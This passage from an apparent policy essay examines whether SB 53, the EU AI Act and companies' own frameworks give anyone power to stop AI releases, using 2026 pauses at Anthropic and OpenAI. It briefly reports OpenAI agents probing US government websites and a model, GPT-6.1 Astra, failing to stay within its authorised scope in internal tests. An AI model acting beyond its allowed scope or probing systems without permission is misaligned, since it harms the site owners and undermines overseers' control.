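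Published documents don't show how anyone makes a decision. They may give a chief executive the final say or require an officer's approval, but they don't show whether the chief executive has ever overruled the safety staff or the officer has ever withheld approval. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policy pages, recorded that in early September 2026 OpenAI replaced a link on its framework page about the Hugging Face attack with one about the safety of GPT-6 Astra, its newest model at the time. Outsiders can follow a company's website this closely and still know nothing about the meeting in which it approved a model.

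A change that follows a law may have another cause, but sometimes the wording makes the cause clear. OpenAI's Irish board oversees risk "for EU purposes", and OpenAI promises in its new framework to publish material changes within 30 days, the same period as in SB 53. Both are hard to explain without the rules. Anthropic, by contrast, justifies its rewritten policy by citing competition rather than any law.

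Anthropic's reporting process is harder to classify, because Anthropic may have changed it in response to SB 53 or may have made the change anyway. In 2025 the officer had to update the board "regularly" on substantial breaches of the policy and overall trends. Under the 2026 policy, the board is to receive quarterly updates on all reports of possible breaches, confirmed or not. SB 53 also requires quarterly reports to directors, and Anthropic introduced a new internal reporting policy in February 2026, a month after the act came into force. But Anthropic (2026) says that policy expands reporting channels and aligns with its rewritten framework, and does not mention the act.

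The comparison could also understate the effect of the rules. Three drafts of the Code were public by March 2025, before either of the earlier documents appeared, so both companies knew roughly what the Code would require. Some of what looks like old practice may have been early preparation for it.

A role can also gain new legal weight, even if it doesn't change, when a company writes it into its SB 53 framework. This effect is small at OpenAI because the appendix its legal document refers to leaves the final decision with the chief executive. The 2026 document doesn't mention the safety committee's power to halt a release.

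### The pauses of 2026

Several developers held back models or training in 2026, which shows that a company can choose safety over speed. Unless a rule, or someone whose position a rule created, stopped a chief executive from doing something they wanted to do, these decisions are not evidence that the rules constrain chief executives.

On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay at Anthropic, but two accounts differ on what the company stopped. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that it postponed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Both present the decision as a way to let safety and security catch up.

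According to Mathur, Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic was acting proactively to meet a higher standard. Anthropic's policy didn't clearly require the delay, since an April amendment had only clarified that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Because the chief executive wanted the delay, it doesn't show whether anyone could have imposed one on him.

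In the same essay, Amodei called for a law that would let regulators block commercial releases, and even training and internal use, if they found the risks unacceptable. He also wants compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders. He probably would not have asked for the blocking power if he believed that existing rules already gave it to someone.

OpenAI's pauses are a better test, because a written rule may have played a part. In August, Reuters reported that OpenAI couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra and had paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stronger controls. This closely resembles the rule in OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework about halting development at that level. If that rule caused the pause, a framework did constrain the company. But the framework was OpenAI's own, and the rule is missing from the document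 it wrote for the regulators.

In September, according to AP, OpenAI also paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed US government websites. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A chief executive would ordinarily want to release a finished model, so this case could be the most revealing. OpenAI's safety committee has the power to halt a release, and its chair testified that it had requested delays before. But no public account appears to attribute the decision to the committee, the Irish board or a duty under SB 53 or the Code. Sam Altman may have made it himself, perhaps after advice he would have found hard to reject.

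Public accounts are weak evidence of why a company paused a release. The company has good reasons to present the pause as its own responsible choice, even if its lawyers insisted on it. A general counsel would warn that a release would break the company's framework in a privileged conversation, which outsiders may never learn about. The minutes of the meeting that shelved GPT-6.1 Astra would be better evidence than all the press reports about it.

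### Enforcement so far

By the beginning of December 2026, the European Commission had been able to enforce the rules for four months. It had told signatories of the Code that in the first year it would treat incomplete compliance as good faith and help them improve. It doesn't appear to have announced any fines, recalls, or findings about who held responsibility inside a developer.

The AI Act doesn't require the Commission to publish a request for information, and it allows a "structured dialogue" with the company before one is made. Much of the early work could therefore happen in private. The dialogue could also lead to a stronger outcome than a fine, because the Commission can make commitments a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk legally binding. For instance, a developer could commit to getting an independent committee's approval before any release that misses a safety criterion.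 If made binding, this commitment would give the committee a legally protected veto, which the Code doesn't provide.

The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act suggests that a case can take years. The act's rules began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission sent the social network X a request for information that October, opened formal proceedings that December, and imposed a €120 million fine, its first under the act, in December 2025. Four months without visible enforcement of the AI Act therefore don't show that the Commission has decided not to act against developers.

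California has been able to enforce SB 53 since January, but no one appears to have sued under it. The state's suit over the Hugging Face attack relies on older laws, and its Attorney General hasn't confirmed any investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. The California State Assembly analysis called the act a "very light-touch approach". Such an act will lead to few lawsuits as long as companies publish what it requires.

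From 2027, SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to report each year on critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General to report each year on warnings from employees. These reports could reveal more about what happens at developers, but they will be anonymous and aggregated. They might show, for example, that staff at large developers sent the state a dozen warnings, but not that one of them concerned a chief executive who had overruled the head of safety.

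New York and Illinois can't penalise anyone until their acts take effect in January 2027. Both will start with disclosure statements, and the Illinois audits will begin a year later.

No authority appears to have used any of these rules to examine who held responsibility inside a company. The closest example is from 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's restructuring under their older powers over charities. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack could be the next opportunity. If it goes ahead, the state's lawyers can demand internal records and question executives under oath, including about who approved the tests and whether anyone objected.

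### Effects without enforcement

A rule can work without penalties if companies obey it. Suppose OpenAI's general counsel read SB 53 in January and persuaded a product team to delay a launch until the transparency report was accurate. The law would have changed the company's behavior and left the Attorney General nothing to investigate. The absence of lawsuits could reflect good compliance, weak enforcement, or requirements so light that companies rarely break them.

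Without any known penalty, OpenAI gave the Irish board a role, returned harmful manipulation to its list of risks and adopted a lower threshold for severe harm. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework. The companies' own references to the law make it fairly clear that the law prompted these changes, but they affect what companies cover and report more than who can stop a release. The rules that do give someone else a say, such as the approval right of Anthropic's board and Trust, come from commitments the companies made for other reasons.

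SB 53 may also have encouraged companies to move commitments into documents it doesn't enforce, since OpenAI and Anthropic now each keep a voluntary policy alongside the framework the law requires. In the disputed release, the head of safety might find the 95% criterion in the voluntary policy and only the word "appropriate" in the required framework. The chief executive could then release the model at 93% and still comply with that framework.
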